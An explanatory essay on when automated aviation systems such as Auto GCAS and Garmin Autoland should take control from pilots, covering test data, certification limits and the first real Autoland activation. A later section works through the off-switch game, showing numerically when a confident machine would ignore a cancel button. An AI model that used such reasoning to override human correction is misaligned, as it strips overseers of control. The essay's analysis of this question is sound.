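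Early in a dive, a capable pilot and an unconscious one can look the same. By the last moment, a capable pilot who had seen the danger would already have pulled up. A pilot who hasn't pulled up by then is probably unconscious, disoriented or distracted, and the same manoeuvre helps in all three cases. The longer the system waits without the pilot pulling up, the more likely it is that the pilot needs help. Waiting also lowers F, because a late pull-up interferes with little that a capable pilot could still want to do. The system needs almost no model of the pilot's reward beyond the assumption that the pilot doesn't want to hit the ground.

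To decide when an Air Force collision avoidance system should take over, its developers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how the pilots then rated their anxiety, which helped show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The developers used these flights to work out a "nuisance budget", the time between the moment when pilots would no longer find an automatic recovery a nuisance and the moment when the hardest possible pull-up would only just clear the ground. Earlier efforts had used height above the ground as the measure, but the same height leaves much less time in a steep dive than in level flight.

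Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, give a mathematical version of the same idea. A recovery is free of nuisance if it meets two conditions. The first is

smallest gap between aircraft and terrain during the recovery = chosen buffer

The second is that at least one control stays at its permitted limit until the aircraft reaches its closest point to the ground. With a 50-metre buffer, a system that keeps the aircraft at least 200 metres from the ground has acted too early. So has one that uses only half its available pull, because a pilot could have waited longer and pulled harder. In simulations, their design avoided the ground in 849 of 850 dives. The definition doesn't include the pilot's aims, so a recovery could satisfy it and still annoy a pilot who had planned to fly lower than the buffer.

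Auto GCAS has three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions with the ground. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide to open-source versions of the technology, explains why the system's purpose comes last. If the system can't verify which way up the aircraft is, it does nothing, because its manoeuvre might fly the aircraft into the ground. The second requirement outranks the third because pilots switch off a system that keeps interrupting them. The harm from a needless takeover, F, therefore has to include the loss of protection on later flights when the system is off.

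Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about what made them trust Auto GCAS. The most important factor was its avoidance of false alarms. The pilots also valued its reliability, the familiar pull-up, and two arrows on the display that come together as a recovery approaches. But the researchers worried that pilots might use the arrows to fly closer to the ground, or fly more aggressively because they expected the system to save them. Either would undermine the design, which assumes that pilots fly as they did without it.

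The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) describes declassified footage of a training flight in which a student pilot lost consciousness after a manoeuvre that reached 8.4 g. The jet dived from 17,000 feet in full afterburner, with its nose 55 degrees below the horizon and its speed above 600 knots. The instructor called "Two, recover!" three times. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive at about 8,700 feet and 650 knots.

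At that speed and angle, the jet would have reached sea level in about ten seconds, and the ground sooner. Altunkaya and Özkol cite research that puts total incapacitation after such a blackout at 28 seconds, so another warning would probably have been useless. Auto GCAS took no account of the unanswered calls and had no measurement of the student's condition. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder. In an undated count, the company, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014.

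### Needless takeovers in light aircraft

A light aircraft can't climb as steeply as a fighter, so its recovery system may have to turn away from a mountain instead of climbing over it. The VAIL Project describes a straight climb and climbing turns to the left and right as possible manoeuvres. A weaker recovery also has to start earlier, when a capable pilot may still be planning to turn.

Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle*, evaluated a version of the system that NASA designed for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They simulated a Cessna 172 in more than 60,000 dangerous or potentially dangerous situations, and the system prevented a collision in 98.45 per cent of them. Many of the failures happened close to stalling speed in very mountainous terrain.

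To measure how often the system would intervene unnecessarily, the researchers fed it position records from more than 8,000 real flights, totalling over 3,000 hours. It would have done so at least once on 34.05 per cent of the flights, mostly near airports. Pilots practising landings or emergency procedures fly towards the ground on purpose, and the system sometimes classified this as an impending crash. The records lacked some details the system needed, such as bank angle, so the researchers had to reconstruct them, and errors in recorded height caused some false alarms. Still, the system usually acted with plenty of room to spare in the simulations, which suggests that it could have waited longer.

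By a rough calculation, this is far from an acceptable rate. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) gives a baseline of 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours of general aviation, mostly small private aircraft. Hook and colleagues say that a ground-avoidance system might prevent up to a quarter of fatal accidents. That would be about 0.007 preventable fatal accidents in 3,000 hours, against some 2,700 flights with a needless intervention. Under the threshold formula, an intervention would be justified only if missing a needed one were about 370,000 times as harmful as making a needless one. National accident rates may not apply to these particular flights, but the rate of needless interventions would still be unacceptable even if the estimate were far off.

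LeClair and colleagues report better results from an FAA-sponsored flight test of NASA's software in a light aircraft with a commercial autopilot. In 53 flights totalling 61.3 hours, they found few nuisance activations, and the aircraft avoided terrain in recreations of real accidents. The tests also exposed critical deficiencies in the software.

A nuisance activation, in which the system works as designed but acts unnecessarily, differs from an erroneous one, which is caused by a fault such as a mistake in the terrain map. An erroneous activation can create a risk of collision where there was none. The proposed limits reflect this difference.

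| Type of failure | Proposed maximum rate |
|---|---|
| Nuisance, cruising at least 1,000 feet above mountainous ground | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Nuisance, flying continuously at very low level in mountains | 1 in 10 flight hours |
| Error that creates a collision risk, near an airport | 1 in 10,000 flight hours |
| Error that creates a collision risk, cruising | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |

A 61-hour test is too short to establish any of these except the second. Even if the true rate of nuisance activations in cruise were one per 100 hours, ten times the limit, the test would have about a 54 per cent chance of recording none. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the system meets the first limit would take about 3,000 hours without a nuisance activation.

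LeClair and colleagues also propose that the system should take over only if its probability of avoiding the terrain is greater than an average pilot's probability of crashing from the same point. Taken literally, this is far too weak. If an average pilot would crash once in 1,000 times, a system that succeeded once in 500 times would pass. Their worked example uses a more sensible test, that the system must fail less often than the pilot would crash. The system failed 1.55 per cent of the time in the Cessna simulations, so by that test it should take over only where an average pilot would crash more often than that. Collisions caused by the system have to count too. If there would be 100 collisions without it, and it prevents 90 but causes five, 15 remain.

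### The first emergency landing by Garmin Autoland

Auto GCAS returns control after a few seconds, which doesn't help a pilot who remains unconscious. Garmin, an American avionics company, developed Emergency Autoland to finish the flight. It chooses an airport using information such as runway length and weather, flies there, radios controllers in a synthetic voice, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. According to The Air Current, the Learjet crash of 1999 inspired the system.

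A pilot or passenger can start Autoland with a button. A passenger may be the best judge of whether the pilot is incapacitated. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* describes a 2009 flight from Florida on which the pilot of a King Air developed an abnormal heart rhythm shortly after take-off. A passenger took the controls and landed safely with help from air traffic controllers, but the pilot died.

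Autoland can also start automatically, for example after a loss of cabin pressure. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* explains that the Garmin system first descends to 15,000 feet, where there is more oxygen, and then starts Autoland if the pilots don't intervene. This gives a capable pilot time to respond, and each moment without a response is further evidence of incapacitation. AVweb's *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* describes a newer version that can also start after a period of pilot inactivity. Inactivity is weaker evidence of incapacitation, since a healthy pilot may have little to do for long stretches of a flight. If capable pilots left the controls alone in half of all periods of a given length, an incapacitated pilot would be at most twice as likely as a capable one to be inactive for that long.

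Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers had taken off from Aspen, Colorado, and was climbing through 23,000 feet when the cabin rapidly lost pressure. The emergency descent and then Autoland engaged automatically. The aircraft flew to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed safely at about 2.20 pm. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* quotes a radio message in which the synthetic voice gave the aircraft's registration, announced "pilot incapacitation" and predicted a landing in 19 minutes.

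The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, later said that neither pilot had been incapacitated. It said both had put on oxygen masks immediately and decided to leave Autoland engaged while they monitored it, ready to take over if anything went wrong. According to FlightGlobal, the company attributed this decision to cloud, mountains, ice, an unexplained loss of pressure and a system that offered no option between full control and none.

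No official finding has confirmed or contradicted this account. The FAA said it was investigating, and the NTSB said it was gathering information to decide whether to investigate. The pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current published its report.

If the operator's account is right, the system announced something false but may still have been right to take over. A loss of cabin pressure at 23,000 feet can soon incapacitate people who don't get oxygen, and the pilots could have cancelled at any time, which kept F fairly low. The announcement also had a drawback, since it led controllers and the fire service to prepare for people who might need medical help. If the system had instead announced that Autoland had control and nobody had cancelled it, the message would have been true whether or not the pilots were awake.

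Autoland may also have made the pilots seem incapacitated. Another pilot recorded one of them saying that they could transmit only on the emergency frequency, and someone else on the radio said the pilots would have to cancel Autoland to change frequency. Their silence on the ordinary frequency was therefore weak evidence about their condition, with a likelihood ratio close to 1 in the terms of the earlier calculation.

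The flight also tested an assumption the regulators had made. Phil Straub, the head of Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that an aircraft which has lost its pilots has little chance of a safe landing, so Garmin could certify Autoland to a lower standard of reliability than the automatic landing systems on airliners. In effect, the regulators set p at 1. When the pilots are capable, what matters is whether Autoland would land more safely than they would, and nobody designed the tests to measure that. The King Air manual restricts Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, although King Air Magazine describes it as useful in other emergencies too. According to The Air Current, the manual omits the fact that the system can't abandon a landing and try again, which pilots would need to know to supervise it.

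By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reports that the King Air flight was still its only recorded use in a real emergency, and that Autoland passed the test "with flying colors". It did land the aircraft, but one landing with two conscious pilots is almost no evidence of how often Autoland will take over needlessly, or fail to take over when it should.

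### When the pilot presses cancel

A cancel button helps only if the machine obeys it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues studied when a machine should obey such a button in their paper *The Off-Switch Game*, which he discussed in his Future of Life Institute interview. If a machine is uncertain whether its plan is good and treats the person overseeing it as perfectly rational, it always does at least as well by letting that person decide whether to switch it off as by acting on its own. If the person can make mistakes, letting them decide may lead to a worse result.

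A simplified version shows why. Suppose a takeover is worth 1 if the aircraft needs it and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving the pilot in control is worth 0. The machine believes with probability q, which is more than a half, that a takeover is needed. If it ignores the cancel button, its expected value is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. If it lets the pilot decide, and the pilot makes the wrong decision with probability e, the expected value is

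q(1 − e) − (1 − q)e = q − e

Obeying the button is worth more than ignoring it, which is worth 2q − 1, when e is less than 1 − q. The machine should therefore obey as long as the pilot is less likely to be wrong than the machine is. At q = 0.9, ignoring the button is worth 0.8. Obeying it is worth 0.85 if the pilot is wrong 5 per cent of the time, but 0.7 if the pilot is wrong 20 per cent of the time.

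As a machine learns, q tends to rise, so it becomes less willing to accept correction from anyone who makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and Smitha Milli examined this effect in *Should Robots be Obedient?* and found that keeping a machine under human control limits how much it can achieve in theory. But that result assumes the machine has the right model of the person. A machine that assumes people care about fewer things than they do disobeys too often.

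A machine in a cockpit might assume that the pilot cares only about height and speed. If the pilot descends towards high ground to escape severe icing, the machine calculates a 0.99 probability that a takeover is needed. If the pilot is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the machine ignores the cancel button, because the 0.1 chance that the pilot is wrong is greater than the 0.01 chance that a takeover is unnecessary. If the model included icing, the probability that a takeover is needed might be 0.7, and the machine should obey, because 0.1 is less than 0.3. Leaving out icing therefore makes the machine disobey when the pilot is acting on information missing from its model.

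Hadfield-Menell argues that machines should obey because designers will almost never list everything that matters. He also accepts that a machine can defer too much. His example is Clippy, the animated paperclip in Microsoft Word, which always went away when told to but offered help so often that it became a joke. Auto GCAS avoids both faults in part by acting rarely and letting the pilot override it.

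The game also assumes that the person can reach the switch, so that leaving it alone is a decision. Leaving the switch alone was a decision on the King Air, according to the operator, but it would not have been on the Learjet. The machine doesn't have to tell these cases apart, because it should carry on in both if nobody cancels.

A pilot who does press cancel is harder to interpret, because someone short of oxygen can be awake and badly confused. Garmin lets the pilot cancel Autoland at any time, so even a confused pilot can override it. A machine that could reject the command would protect that pilot, but it would sometimes also reject a capable pilot's command, and it would be more dangerous when its own sensors or maps were wrong. Straub said that Garmin also worried about frantic passengers, so it designed the touchscreen to keep their hands away from the flight controls and the disconnect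 button.

### Airliners with one pilot

On an airliner, the other pilot can usually tell whether a silent colleague is incapacitated by speaking to them and looking at them, which gives much stronger evidence than an unanswered radio call. The other pilot can also take the controls, and can easily hand them back if the takeover was needless. With only one pilot on the flight deck, the evidence would have to come from sensors or from people on the ground.

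The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has studied whether airlines could leave one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests, and whether they could eventually fly with only one pilot. It concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpit designs, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that having one pilot at the controls during the cruise would be as safe as having two. The difficulties included fatigue, detecting incapacitation, and the loss of a second person to check for mistakes.

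EASA has approved emergency automatic landing on the Pilatus PC-12 PRO, a single-engine turboprop. When a small aircraft's only pilot collapses, even an imperfect automatic landing is far better than none. But an airline that removed the second pilot would be relying on the machine to replace someone who can already recognise the emergency and land the aircraft.
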